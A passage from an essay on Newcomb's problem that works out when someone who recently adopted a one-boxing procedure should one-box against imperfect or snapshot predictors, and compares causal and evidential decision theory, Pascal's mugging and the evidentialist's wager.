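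Neal illustrates this with a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which an oracle called Cassandra is right 99% of the time. Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant, who is one, takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. The story seems intended to mock two-boxers, but Neal points out that the student knew how her classmates choose and could have deduced that the box was empty. He then changes the story so that the student has just arrived from a career in military intelligence and hasn't heard what her classmates think. If she considers herself typical, her own choice may indicate what most philosophy students do, and therefore what Cassandra expected. If she thinks her background makes her unusual, she has no reason to believe that the 99% accuracy rate applies to her.

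A woman who recently changed her decision procedure is in the same position as the former intelligence officer. A predictor could be right about 99% of forty-year-old women with her education and wrong about nearly all of those who changed their procedure at thirty-nine. Neal makes it a formal condition of a genuine Newcomb problem that, given your choice, nothing else you know should alter your probability that the forecast was correct. Her knowledge that she changed her procedure violates this condition unless the predictor took the change into account.

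Neal discusses an experiment that provides some evidence of how well past choices predict this one. Shafir and Tversky told 40 people that a program from MIT had analysed their answers in a series of earlier games and forecast their choice of boxes. There was no such program, and 65% of the participants took one box. The experimenters later found a simple rule, based on the earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal thinks these figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy, because the experimenters chose it using the same 40 people, but he finds it plausible that a similar rule could do significantly better than chance. However, all the answers came from a single session of about 40 minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about forecasts based on choices made decades ago.

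Neal concludes that you should take both boxes in all of these buildable cases. He makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor, which he believes would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. If such a simulation is conscious, the person deciding cannot tell whether she is the participant or the simulation, and he argues that even causal decision theory then recommends taking one box. Neal designed the buildable cases so that causal and evidential decision theory would disagree, so an evidential decision theorist can accept his whole account of how these predictors work and still reject his conclusion about those cases.

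### How one description can fit two different problems

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, trace the whole dispute to missing details of this kind. Let y be your choice and g the predictor's guess. There are two ways to write the probability of a given choice and guess occurring together:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

The two lines are algebraically equivalent, but Wolpert and Benford argue that they suggest different games, depending on who controls which factor. In the upper line's game, the predictor fixes how its guess depends on your choice, P(g | y), and you fix only how likely you are to make each choice, P(y). If the predictor is accurate, you should one-box. In the lower line's game, the predictor fixes how likely each guess is, P(g), and you fix your choice independently of the guess. The dominance argument then applies,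 so you should take both boxes.

You cannot play both games at once. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time about one-boxers and two-boxers alike, and you decide by tossing a fair coin. When it guesses one-boxing, you will one-box 90% of the time, and when it guesses two-boxing, only 10% of the time. So your choice varies with the guess, but the game in which you take both boxes assumes it doesn't. Wolpert and Benford prove the same result for any accuracy above one half, unless you are certain to make one particular choice. They conclude that Newcomb's question isn't properly posed until you say which game it is, and that it then has a single correct answer.

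Neal objects that treating the guess as unconnected with the choice discards the problem's defining feature, that the predictor has some skill, and he adds that this skill does not require the choice to cause the guess. This is a good answer for the standard problem, which specifies that the predictor is skilled at forecasting the choice in front of you. The forty-year-old knows only that a predictor examined her at some point. If it was a forward predictor, its guess is correlated with her present choice, as in the one-boxing game. If it took a snapshot when she was twenty-two, its guess is the same whatever she does now, and one-boxing would leave her with nothing.

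### What to ask about a predictor

These questions would settle most of what she needs to know:

- When did the predictor last add to its information about her? The date on which it filled the box does not matter.
- Did it study how she reasons, or only traits and records? If only traits, did adopting the procedure change any of them?
- Did it assume that she would stay as she was, or did it try to work out how she would change?
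- Whose choices make up its record, and how did it do with people who changed their procedure between the examination and the choice?
- Can she already work out its forecast from what she knows about herself and its method?

If she does not know when the predictor examined her, she should spread her probability over the times when it could have done so and had some reason to. A small child has no view about the boxes, so a predictor that wanted useful information would probably have waited until she was older. If it was equally likely to examine her at any time since she was fifteen, f is one in twenty-five.

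If she does not know the predictor's method, she should not infer from its good record that it foresaw her conversion, since the record may include few converts. She can divide her confidence among the three kinds of predictor. Her choice gives her no evidence about a snapshot from before the conversion, or about a forecast from traits whose result she can already work out. It gives her some evidence if the predictor took its snapshot last year, and a good deal if it was a forward predictor. The evidential calculation has a low threshold, so even a small probability of a forward predictor may be enough to meet it.

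## Calculate whether a short period is long enough

Suppose the forty-year-old has established that she faces a snapshot predictor. Suppose also that if it examined her in the past year, its reading is really linked to her present choice, so she is right to treat the choice as evidence about the reading. That link is controversial and is tested separately later, but assuming it for now, she can calculate whether one year in forty is long enough.

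No published work seems to contain this calculation. Figures without a named source are illustrations and hold only under their stated assumptions.

### The condition for one-boxing

As before, f is the probability that the examination fell within her adoption period. Let a be the chance that an examination within the period reads "one-box" if she one-boxes now, and let b be the chance that it reads "two-box" if she two-boxes now. (In the earlier inequality, a − b > K/M, the letter b stood for the chance of a favourable forecast for a two-boxer. Here b is the chance of a correct reading, so the chance of a favourable one is 1 − b.)

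An examination before the period might also have read "one-box", perhaps because the predictor made a mistake. Let c be the chance of that. It is the same whatever she does now, because a snapshot of her old procedure contains no information about the new one. The probability that the million is in the box is then:

- fa + (1 − f)c if she one-boxes
- f(1 − b) + (1 − f)c if she two-boxes

The difference between them is f(a + b − 1), since the terms with c cancel. One-boxing therefore adds f(a + b − 1)M to her expected payoff and costs her K, so it is better when

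f(a + b − 1)M > K.

The factor a + b − 1 is the earlier difference a − b in the new notation, applied only to readings within the period. Lewis's condition on average reliability is equivalent to a + b − 1 > K/M, so uncertainty about the date of the examination multiplies the left-hand side by f. The derivation assumes that value is proportional to money, that the predictor examined her once, and that her choice is no evidence of when the examination took place.

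The closest published parallel is an example in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024). In it, a predictor that is right 75% of the time works by tossing a coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulated agent one-boxes. If it lands heads, the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty at random. In the notation used here, f is 1/2, a and b are both 1, and c is 1/2. The box is full with probability 0.75 for a one-boxer, whose expected payoff is $750,000, and 0.25 for a two-boxer, whose expected payoff is $251,000. Heads corresponds to the first thirty-nine years in her case, because in both the contents of the box do not depend on what the agent would now choose.

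### One year in forty

Suppose the predictor was equally likely to examine her at any moment of her forty years, so f is 1/40, and suppose a and b are both 0.95. Then f(a + b − 1) is 0.025 × 0.9 = 0.0225. One-boxing gains her an expected $22,500 and costs her $1,000, so one year is easily long enough.

She should still expect to win nothing if she one-boxes. If every examination before her conversion would have given the result "two-box", the probability that the box is full when she one-boxes is only 0.02375, so more than 97 times in 100 she goes home with nothing. If she two-boxes, she is sure of at least $1,000. The calculation favours one-boxing because the prize is so large. It would favour two-boxing if she needed the $1,000 so badly that it was worth more than 2.25% of the million to her, instead of the usual 0.1%.

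Setting the two sides of the condition equal gives the shortest period that is long enough. With a and b at 0.95, f must be at least 0.001/0.9, or about 0.0011. Forty years contain 14,610 days, so the break-even period is about 16 days. With a one-year period, one-boxing would break even if the readings were barely better than chance, with a and b both at 0.52.

The break-even period depends far more on the size of the prize. Neal notes that writers on Newcomb's problem often reduce the ratio of M to K from 1,000 to 100 or 10, perhaps because this makes it more plausible that value is proportional to money. In the ordinary problem, even a ratio of 10 requires only a predictor that is right more than 55% of the time, but the lower ratio matters much more when the adoption period is short.

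| Ratio of M to K | Break-even period in 40 years if a and b are 0.95 | Break-even period in 40 years if a and b are 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 days | 73 days |
| 100 | 162 days | 2 years |
| 10 | 4.4 years | 20 years |

With readings that are 95% accurate, her one year is too short for any prize below about $44,400.

These periods are all based on the assumption that the predictor could have examined her at any moment of her life. If it examined her at a random moment in the last two years, f is 0.5 and the expected gain is $450,000. If it picked one of her tenth, twentieth, thirtieth and fortieth birthdays at random, f is 0.25 and the expected gain is $225,000. If she learns that the examination took place more than a year ago, f is 0. One-boxing then costs her $1,000 and gains her nothing, no matter how accurate the readings are or how large the prize is.

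The calculation also assumes she was fully converted on the first day. People often accept an argument some time before they would act on it when money is at stake. If a reading taken in the first six months would not have helped predict what she does now, and a and b have been 0.95 since then, only the last six months contribute to the expected gain, which falls to $11,250. If her commitment grew gradually, she can divide the year into shorter periods, multiply the probability of an examination in each period by that period's a + b − 1, and add the results.

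### Predictors that take several readings

A careful predictor might examine her more than once. Suppose it picks its moments independently and at random from her forty years, every reading before her conversion is "two-box", and every later reading matches what she will now do. The table gives the expected gain from one-boxing under several rules for filling the box, and the adoption period she would need for that gain to reach $1,000.

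| The predictor fills the box if it gets | Expected gain with a one-year period | Break-even period |
|---|---|---|
| "One-box" from a single reading | $25,000 | 15 days |
| "One-box" from at least one of two readings | $49,375 | 7 days |
| "One-box" from both of two readings | $625 | 15 months |
| "One-box" from at least two of three readings | $1,844 | 9 months |
| "One-box" from at least three of five readings | $150 | 23 months |

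If two readings must both be "one-box", both must fall within the year, which has a probability of (1/40)², or 1 in 1,600. One-boxing is then worth $625 in expectation, and she should take the thousand. For a majority of three, the probability is 3f²(1 − f) + f³. The first term covers the three ways in which exactly two readings can fall within the year, and the second covers all three falling within it. The total is about 0.0018, which gives an expected gain of $1,844, just enough to justify one-boxing. A majority of five requires at least three readings within the year, and the expected gain drops to $150.

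Neal uses the same formula for a different problem, in which the predictor simulates a participant three times and follows the majority. Each simulation one-boxes with a probability p that the participant chooses, so p replaces f. He finds that the best p is slightly below 1, because an occasional two-boxing simulation rarely changes the majority. The participant sometimes gets the extra thousand and gains about eight cents on average over always one-boxing. The forty-year-old's f is close to 0, so she is at a disadvantage because an occasional "one-box" reading among many "two-box" readings rarely changes the majority.

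Cooper and colleagues describe a less reliable version, in which one twin's choice depends on three simulations of the other. With probability 5/6 she does what most of the simulations do, and with probability 1/6 she does the opposite. If the forty-year-old's predictor used its three readings in this way, her expected gain would be two-thirds of $1,844, or about $1,229, and one year would still be barely long enough.

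Taking more readings usually helps a predictor forecast people who have not changed. But if someone has only recently adopted a new procedure, the majority of readings from her whole life is a worse guide to her present choice than a single reading, because the majority is more likely to reflect her old procedure. The majority becomes the better guide once she has held the new procedure for more than half of the period from which the predictor takes its readings.

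Her earlier views made no difference with a single reading, but they can matter a great deal with several. Suppose that before her conversion a reading was equally likely to be "one-box" or "two-box", and that the predictor requires two "one-box" readings. The box is then full with probability 0.2627 if she one-boxes and 0.2377 if she two-boxes, so her expected gain is $25,000 rather than $625. The gain is larger because one of the two required readings can now be an old one, and a single examination in the past year is often enough to provide the other. The timing of the examinations matters too. If the predictor took both readings in the same week, then almost certainly both fell inside the year or both fell outside it, and the gain is again close to $25,000.

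### Splitting the problem into cases

Nate Soares argues that imperfect predictors raise no new difficulty. He divides the problem into a case where the predictor is accurate about you and a case where it is not. If it is not, everybody agrees that you should take the thousand. Followers of the competing decision theories also agree to weight each case by its probability. So if they disagree about the whole problem, they must disagree about the case where the predictor is perfect. Soares calls this a theorem, though he has only sketched a proof. He uses it to argue that people who say real predictors are never perfect still have to decide what to do insofar as the predictor is accurate.

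A predictor can be right even if its forecast doesn't depend on the choice, as in the town where it forecast one-boxing for everybody. Soares agrees that what matters is whether the forecast was sensitive to the choice. In his example, a predictor has a 95% chance of reasoning correctly about you. In the other 5% of cases it makes a mistake but still has an even chance of reaching the right answer. It is therefore right 97.5% of the time, but its forecast depends on your choice only 95% of the time. He thinks an imperfect predictor is equivalent to such a mixture of correct reasoning and chance in most simple problems, where all that matters is whether the predictor was right, though he concedes that this isn't true of every problem.

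The forty-year-old can treat "it examined me during the past year" as one of these cases if her choice gives her no evidence about the date of the examination, and if the forecast from any earlier examination would have been the same whatever she does now.

To meet the first condition, she should define the period by the calendar. If she defined it as the time she sincerely held the new procedure, taking both boxes would suggest that she had never quite adopted it, and f would depend on her choice. If the period is the last twelve months, f stays the same whichever choice she makes, and any insincerity that the predictor could detect makes b higher. The condition would still fail if the predictor tended to examine eventual one-boxers late in life and eventual two-boxers early. She would then have to calculate the probability of a full box separately for each choice.

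A snapshot predictor meets the second condition as long as she knows what her earlier views were, but a forward predictor doesn't, because it may have foreseen when she was twenty-two what she would do at forty. Some cases outside the year would then also be sensitive to her choice, and the formula would underestimate the value of one-boxing.

Even with a snapshot predictor, 5% of the readings taken during the year are wrong, so an examination in that period differs from Soares's accurate case. She has to split that possibility again, into a 90% chance that the reading depends on her choice and a 10% chance that it is no better than a coin toss. This gives the whole problem a sensitive case with probability 0.0225 and an insensitive case with probability 0.9775. One-boxing gains her $999,000 in the sensitive case and loses her $1,000 in the insensitive one. Her expected gain from one-boxing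 is therefore $21,500, which equals the original $22,500 minus $1,000.

The split is valid, but she still has to weight the two cases by their probabilities. If she had adopted the procedure a week ago, she would still one-box in the sensitive case, but that case would have a probability of only about 0.0004. One-boxing would gain her about $430 in expectation and cost her $1,000. A causal decision theorist can accept the same split and take both boxes in both cases, because the choice does not affect what is in the box.

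### Predictors that reward two-boxing

The running case specifies that the predictor rewards people it expects to one-box. But someone who only suspects that a predictor has examined her may not know what it rewards. A rival predictor could put the million in the box if it expects her to take both boxes, perhaps because its designer favors causal decision theory.

Let g be the probability that she faces the usual predictor and h the probability that she faces the rival, and suppose that f, a and b are the same for both. One-boxing raises her chance of the million if she faces the usual predictor and lowers it by the same amount if she faces the rival. The condition becomes

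(g − h) f(a + b − 1)M > K.

With her figures, she should one-box only if (g − h) × $22,500 exceeds $1,000, which requires g − h to exceed about 0.044. If she gives the usual predictor a probability of 53% and the rival 47%, one-boxing gains her an expected $1,350, so she should one-box. At 52% and 48%, it gains her $900, so she should take both boxes. Her total probability of having met a predictor makes no difference. If the two predictors are equally likely, whether at 1% or 50% each, their effects cancel and she should take both boxes.

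The two predictors may also have examined her at different times. Suppose the usual one picked a moment from her whole life, while the rival picked one from the last two years. The rival is then twenty times as likely to have examined her since she adopted the procedure. If she is 95% likely to face the usual predictor and 5% likely to face the rival, one-boxing gains her an expected $21,375 from the usual predictor but loses her an expected $22,500 from the rival. She should therefore take both boxes, even though the usual predictor is much more likely. When she has only recently adopted the procedure, even an unlikely rival can change her decision if it examined her recently.

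Critics of Pascal's wager make a similar objection. Pascal argued that it is rational to live as though God exists because the possible reward is so great. The critics reply that a different god might reward unbelief. The forty-year-old is in a better position than Pascal's gambler if she has evidence about her predictor, such as a record of whom it has paid. Without such evidence, she has little basis for saying that g exceeds h at all, let alone by 0.044.

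### A huge prize and a vanishing period

For any f above zero, a large enough M satisfies the condition. Suppose she adopted the procedure one minute ago, the examination came at a random moment of her forty years, and a and b are 0.95. One-boxing then has the higher expected payoff if the prize exceeds about $23 billion. If she adopted it one second ago, the prize has to exceed about $1.4 trillion.

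This resembles Pascal's mugging, which *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) traces to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A mugger threatens you with an astronomical punishment unless you hand over some money. You are almost certain that he can't carry out the threat, but if you maximise expected value, you pay him, because the punishment is so great that its expected harm outweighs the loss of the money.

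In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023), the devil offers a dying person a series of trades. She starts with a ticket that guarantees her one more year of happy life. Each trade multiplies the number of years by ten and reduces the probability of getting them by 0.1%, and each seems worth accepting. After 50,000 trades, her chance of getting anything is less than one in 10²¹, and she dies that night.

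The same series is possible with adoption periods. It starts with the forty-year-old's year and her million, and each step shortens the period by 0.1% and multiplies the prize by ten. The first step removes about nine hours, and few one-boxers would change their minds over that. After some 17,300 steps, she has held the procedure for less than a second.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value such gambles has one of three unwelcome results. Under a reckless theory, one should give up any sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough gain. Under a timid theory, one should sometimes refuse a slightly smaller chance of a prize, however much larger the prize becomes. The only alternative is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. They also show that, for someone who maximises expected value, recklessness amounts to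 holding that the value of prizes has no upper limit.

An upper limit on how much a prize could be worth to the forty-year-old would give her a minimum adoption period. If no prize could be worth more to her than 100,000 times the thousand, any period shorter than about four hours would be too short, whatever the predictor offered. A limit is plausible for money, since there is only so much one person can do with it. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that one is plausible for some other goods, and they argue that timid theories have strange results of their own. Under these theories, events in remote parts of space and time, which we cannot influence, could greatly affect which act is best.

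She could instead ignore probabilities below some threshold, a view that Beckstead and Thomas attribute to Smith and Monton. A crude version fails even in the running case. With a threshold of one in 10,000, she would ignore the possibility that the predictor examined her last Tuesday, and likewise for every other day of the past year, although the probability that it examined her on one of those days is one in forty. She has to apply the threshold to the whole period. The probability that the forecast depends on her choice, 0.0225, is then far above any threshold people usually have in mind.

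Other writers reject the demand for maximisation. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), which proposes replacing expected value with stochastic dominance, treats a preference for tiny chances of enormous prizes as at best optional. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of payoff, and a better chance for some level. Taken by themselves, neither of the forty-year-old's options dominates the other, because one-boxing gives her a better chance of a million and two-boxing a better chance of at least a thousand. The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a response to Beckstead and Thomas, goes further and argues that formal decision theory breaks down when values are huge, and that people can then set it aside without being irrational.

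That freedom would be a weak reason to ignore the running case, where the prize is an ordinary sum and the probabilities are like those people consider when they buy insurance. It is a much stronger reason when only an enormous prize could make one-boxing worthwhile. A larger offer may also be less credible. If the chance that the predictor can pay falls as fast as the prize grows, raising the prize adds nothing to the expected gain. Rival predictors are also a bigger problem, because an enormous M magnifies even a tiny difference between g and h, and she may have no idea which is greater.

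An enormous prize could change her decision even if she has learned that the examination took place more than a year ago. For a prize of a million dollars, she would treat f as zero. But records can be wrong, and she might allow a one-in-a-billion chance that the predictor examined her last month. If she maximises expected value without any upper limit, that chance alone would make her leave the thousand once the prize exceeds about $1.1 trillion.

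## Check what causal and evidential reasoning say about the link

The forty-year-old's expected gain of $22,500 from one-boxing depends on her choice today being evidence about what the predictor read during the past year. Causal decision theorists reject this kind of evidence as a reason to act. Even some evidential decision theorists doubt that a person who knows her own mind gets any evidence from her choice.

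### Once the examination is over

Uncertainty about when the examination took place doesn't affect the dominance argument. Suppose a reading within the adoption period gives "one-box" with probability 0.95, and an earlier reading never does. The table shows her expected payoffs, calculated using CDT, for several values of f.

| f | Probability that the box is full | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
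| 0 | 0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 1/40 | 0.02375 | $23,750 | $24,750 |
| 1/2 | 0.475 | $475,000 | $476,000 |
| 1 | 0.95 | $950,000 | $951,000 |

A larger f raises her expected payoff, but two-boxing pays $1,000 more in every row. So on CDT, forty years with the procedure would give her no more reason to one-box than one year does.

Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* sets out a related argument for two-boxing. If the agent knew what was in the opaque box, she would take both boxes, whether it was full or empty. She can work this out without looking, and it seems sensible for her to do what she would do if she were better informed. An evidentialist can reply that knowing the contents changes the problem, because her choice would no longer be evidence about them, and that evidence was the whole case for one-boxing.

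A causal decision theorist has much more to gain if an examination may still lie ahead. Suppose the woman will face the boxes next week, and there is a 10% chance that the predictor hasn't examined her yet and will do so before then. If it reads her with 95% accuracy, keeping her procedure instead of dropping it raises the chance of a favourable reading from 0.05 to 0.95. Keeping it is then worth 0.1 × 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $90,000, and costs her at most the $1,000 she will leave behind. CDT therefore recommends keeping the procedure, whether she adopted it last year or this morning, as long as the chance that the examination is still to come exceeds about 0.11%.

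Even if the predictor has already filled today's boxes, what she does with them could affect a later predictor. Say there is a 5% chance that another predictor will one day offer her the same sums. Say also that leaving the thousand today makes that predictor 10 percentage points more likely to expect one-boxing, because it strengthens her habit or goes on her record. This is worth $5,000 to her. Against it she has to set the $1,000 she gives up today and at most $50 in expectation for the thousand she may have to give up next time. She would then one-box for the same reason that a shopkeeper gives a refund to a customer who might come back. (If she might herself be a simulation that the predictor is running, she has another causal reason, which depends on how the predictor works.)

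### What she learns from her own choice

EDT's advice depends on how much she learns from her choice. Evidentialists have had to think hard about this because of the smoking lesion problem, which Sjölander describes as a standard example of what statisticians call confounding. EDT seems to advise against smoking in that case, which almost everyone thinks is bad advice.

The usual answer is the tickle defence. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them a craving, and a person can feel that craving (the "tickle") before she decides. Whether or not she feels it, she already has the evidence about the lesion that smoking would provide, so EDT allows her to smoke.

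The philosopher Ellery Eells extended the defence to Newcomb's problem in the early 1980s. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the main assumption. Something about a person must lead both to her choice and to the prediction. Eells assumed that in a rational person it can lead to the choice only by giving her beliefs and desires that make that choice seem best. If T is everything she knows about her beliefs and desires, then

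P(full | one-box and T) = P(full | two-box and T).

The difference between the two probabilities is zero, so on EDT she should take both boxes, as on CDT. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, reports that José Luis Bermúdez holds a similar view. Bermúdez thinks that in realistic cases people can get all the readily available information about the prediction before they choose, so they learn nothing new from the choice.

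If the forty-year-old faces a snapshot predictor, she needs to know whether she was sincere during the past year. Suppose the predictor could tell with 95% accuracy whether she had really adopted the procedure. If she is certain that she had, then whatever she does today, a reading from that year was favourable with probability 0.95 and the box is full with probability 0.02375. On EDT she should then take both boxes, so complete confidence in her conversion removes the case for one-boxing rather than strengthening it.

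It is different if she has doubts. Let r₁ be the probability that she was sincere all year, given that she one-boxes today, and let r₂ be the same probability given that she two-boxes. One-boxing then adds

$22,500 × (r₁ − r₂)

to her expected payoff. The original figure of $22,500 assumed that her choice would settle the matter, so that r₁ − r₂ was 1. If leaving the thousand would make her 95% sure of her sincerity, and taking it would leave her only 35% sure, the gain is $13,500. It covers the $1,000 cost as long as the difference exceeds about 0.044. Many recent converts would pass this test. She accepted an argument a year ago, but she may never have had to act on it with money in front of her.

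Lewis replied that the tickle defence works for a fully rational person, if being rational includes knowing yourself, but that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Such a person may be unable to tell how strong her desires are until she acts, or something besides her beliefs and desires may influence her. Schwarz, in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, doubts that a rational person has to know her own desires. She has to choose the best act given her actual desires, and she could do that reliably without being able to say what they are.

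Perhaps she could find out by thinking for longer. Brian Skyrms modelled this as a process in which she leans more and more towards whichever act currently has the higher evidential value. In his model, the difference between the two probabilities of a full box shrinks to zero as she becomes certain what she will do. If she starts out undecided, the difference is large and she moves towards one-boxing. When the difference has shrunk to K/M, or 0.001, the two acts have equal evidential value and she stops, almost sure that she will one-box.

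Huttegger sees no reason for her to stop there, since her choice would still carry information she could get by reflecting further. In his model, the difference keeps shrinking whether or not she is close to a decision. It eventually falls below 0.001, so even if she was moving towards one-boxing, she turns back and takes both boxes. He restricts this result to people who choose with what he calls integrity, meaning that only their beliefs, their desires and the decision rule they think correct determine the choice. If hidden factors also play a part, and the predictor knows more about them than she does, her choice may still be evidence after she has finished deliberating. A woman who suspects that thirty-nine years of habit will determine her choice does not meet Huttegger's condition.

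Schwarz has a simpler doubt about learning from deliberation. Once the agent is certain what she will do, she has made up her mind, and the information comes too late to help. Until then, each option is still good or bad news for her.

### An evidentialist's reply

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed defends EDT and, on Schwarz's account, accepts the tickle defence in medical cases. He also has a version that requires less self-knowledge. On this version, if you refrain from smoking only because smoking is bad news, you learn only that you are the sort of person who acts on such reasons, which has no bearing on whether you have the lesion.

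The argument has a different result when there is a predictor. If the forty-year-old leaves the thousand because taking it would be bad news, she again learns that she acts on such reasons, even with cash in front of her. But a predictor that examined her reasoning last spring was trying to find out whether she does. An evidentialist can therefore smoke in the medical case and still one-box here, provided she wasn't already sure how she would reason under pressure.

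Ahmed also gives a case in which self-knowledge cannot break the link. As Kment describes it, you are certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything you do, and you must either raise your arm or keep it down. Each act is a bet on the proposition P that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws, made it inevitable that you would keep your arm down.

| | P is true | P is false |
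|---|---|---|
| You raise your arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| You keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

You can't affect yesterday or the laws of nature, so standard versions of CDT say you should raise your arm, which pays $9 more whether or not P is true. But P is true exactly when you keep your arm down, whatever you know about your motives. So you lose $1 if you raise it and win $1 if you keep it down. Ahmed concludes that you should keep it down, and Kment agrees.

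A forward predictor that had studied everything leading up to the woman's choice would come close to this case. She could not work out its forecast just from having been sincere last year, because it was trying to predict her state of mind when she chooses today. A snapshot predictor that examined her at twenty-two is nothing like this case.

Kment thinks that both sides are partly right. On his theory, she should evaluate her options evidentially on the assumption that facts beyond her influence determine what she does, and causally on the assumption that they don't. She should then average the two results, with weights that depend on how likely she thinks each assumption is. If the weights are her probabilities, and her evidence about the predictor is the same on both assumptions, one-boxing is better when her probability for the first assumption exceeds $1,000/$22,500, or about 0.044.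 This only illustrates how his theory could apply to her, but it suggests that a causal decision theorist who takes determinism seriously can't dismiss the $22,500 as quickly as the dominance argument would allow.

### What her choice reveals about the years before

Her choice may be evidence about how a predictor would have read her before the conversion, although the original calculation assumed it was not. Schwarz describes a case in which a present choice is evidence about an earlier self. You have taken a pill that stops you forming memories for a few minutes, and someone offers you a transparent box with $10 and an opaque one with either $1,000 or nothing. He tells you that you faced the same choice yesterday, after the same pill, and that he put $1,000 in the opaque box today only if you left the $10 yesterday. You can't remember what you did, but you probably did whatever you are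 about to do now.

The forty-year-old has no such gap in her memory. She knows roughly what she thought at twenty-two, but she may be much less sure how firmly she thought it. Perhaps she agreed with the dominance argument in conversation but would have hesitated in front of real boxes, and a good predictor might have noticed. If she leaves the thousand today, this may be a sign that she always leaned somewhat towards leaving it.

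Let c₁ be the probability that an examination before the conversion read "one-box", given that she one-boxes now, and let c₂ be the same probability given that she two-boxes. The condition for one-boxing becomes

[f(a + b − 1) + (1 − f)(c₁ − c₂)]M > K.

Suppose that one-boxing now raises the probability of an earlier leaning from 0.25 to 0.30, and that the predictor would have detected any such leaning. The earlier years then add 0.975 × 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $48,750, more than twice what the adoption period contributes, bringing the total to $71,250. These figures are invented, but the earlier years are thirty-nine times as long as the adoption period, so even weak evidence about them has a large effect on the total. A difference of just over 0.001 between c₁ and c₂ would cover the cost of one-boxing by itself.

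The evidence could also point the other way. Some people adopt a view enthusiastically because they used to hold the opposite view just as enthusiastically. If she thinks she is like that, leaving the thousand today suggests that she was once an especially firm two-boxer. If this lowers the probability of a favourable early reading from 0.25 to 0.22, the earlier years subtract $29,250. That is more than the $22,500 the adoption period adds, so she should take both boxes.

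She has no good way to measure a difference of three or five percentage points in how a predictor would have read her as a young woman, but she can ask what changed her mind. If the argument made explicit something she had half believed for years, c₁ is probably higher than c₂. If it reversed a view she had defended at length, she should not rely on the earlier years at all. The tickle defence also applies here, because if she is certain how a predictor would have read her then, c₁ and c₂ are equal. A woman who is sure how a predictor would have read her in the past year, but unsure about her twenties, would therefore get all her evidence from the years before she adopted the procedure.

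### The golf swing

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), who wrote the story about Cassandra, defend one-boxing in *The philosopher's paradox* without relying on EDT. They argue that a rational person's beliefs, desires and decisions fit together over time. Her psychological make-up therefore shapes both what a predictor sees in her and what she later chooses, so the prediction and the choice have a common cause. In their view, the dominance argument is wrong to treat the choice as an isolated event at the last moment.

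They compare the decision to a golf swing. The follow-through cannot affect the ball's flight because the ball has already left the club. Yet golfers who don't follow through hit bad shots, because nobody can perform the first half of a good swing without being on course for the second. They imagine a golfer with an injured shoulder who reasons that she may as well stop as soon as she has hit the ball. If she has hit it well, she loses nothing by stopping, and if she has hit it badly, following through won't help. She hits one bad shot after another and wonders what was wrong with her reasoning.

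A person who has recently changed her decision procedure can still be coherent. Viger and colleagues expect rational people to revise their beliefs when they notice a contradiction, and they accept that a player may change her mind several times after the interview. The forty-year-old changed her procedure because an argument convinced her, and the traits that made her open to it may date from childhood, so her earlier self and her present choice probably share causes.

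But this helps her only if those causes also shaped the forecast. A forward predictor may have picked them up, while a snapshot from when she was twenty-two recorded only the view she held then. If she adopted her procedure later, choosing by it now doesn't show her what was predicted from that snapshot. If the predictor examined her last spring, the examination and the choice can both reflect the new procedure.

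Viger and colleagues accept a similar limit. They agree that if a contestant falls ill after her interview and a friend plays in her place, the friend should take both boxes, because nothing links the friend's choice to the forecast. A convert is in much the same position as the friend if the forecast rests on a snapshot from eighteen years ago, even though the predictor examined the convert herself.

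They could answer that a predictor with such a good record must be sensitive to the whole chain of causes leading to the choice, a view they hold even about predictions made in the remote past. That inference is reasonable for Cassandra, because they assume her success is no accident. If she had only been lucky, they would take both boxes. The inference is harder to make for the forty-year-old because, as noted earlier, her predictor's record may include few converts.

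Much of Viger and colleagues' dispute with Lewis is about what would have happened if a successful one-boxer had taken both boxes. Lewis held the past fixed except for a tiny miracle just before the choice, so he concluded that she would have received $1,001,000. Viger and colleagues object that the miracle would turn a committed one-boxer into a two-boxer at the last instant, despite her whole psychological history. They think we should instead suppose that she had already been a different sort of person, in which case the opaque box would have been empty.

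Even if they are right about this, the difference may not reach far into a recent convert's past. Never having come across the argument that persuaded her last year might be enough for her to take both boxes today. She would still have been exactly the same at twenty-two, and so would any snapshot taken then.

### If she is unsure which theory is right

She may not have to settle the dispute between CDT and EDT before she chooses. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that someone who is unsure should hedge. If much more is at stake on one theory, and she doesn't think it far less likely than the other, she should choose the act that is best on that theory.

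They support this with two cases. In the first, the transparent box holds a stick of gum, and the opaque box holds a million doses of a cure for a fatal disease if the predictor expected one-boxing. Most of us would feel we should leave the gum. In the second, the transparent box holds a million doses, and the opaque box holds a million doses and a stick of gum if the predictor expected one-boxing. Now it seems right to take both boxes. EDT recommends one-boxing in both cases and CDT recommends two-boxing in both, so neither theory by itself explains why our answer changes. In a study that MacAskill and colleagues helped run, participants were also more likely to one-box when more was at stake according to EDT than according to CDT.

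One way to hedge is to weight each theory's verdict by how likely she thinks the theory is. Let e be her credence in EDT, with the rest in CDT. According to EDT, one-boxing leaves her $22,500 − $1,000 = $21,500 better off in expectation, and according to CDT it leaves her $1,000 worse off. One-boxing is therefore better when

e × $21,500 > (1 − e) × $1,000,

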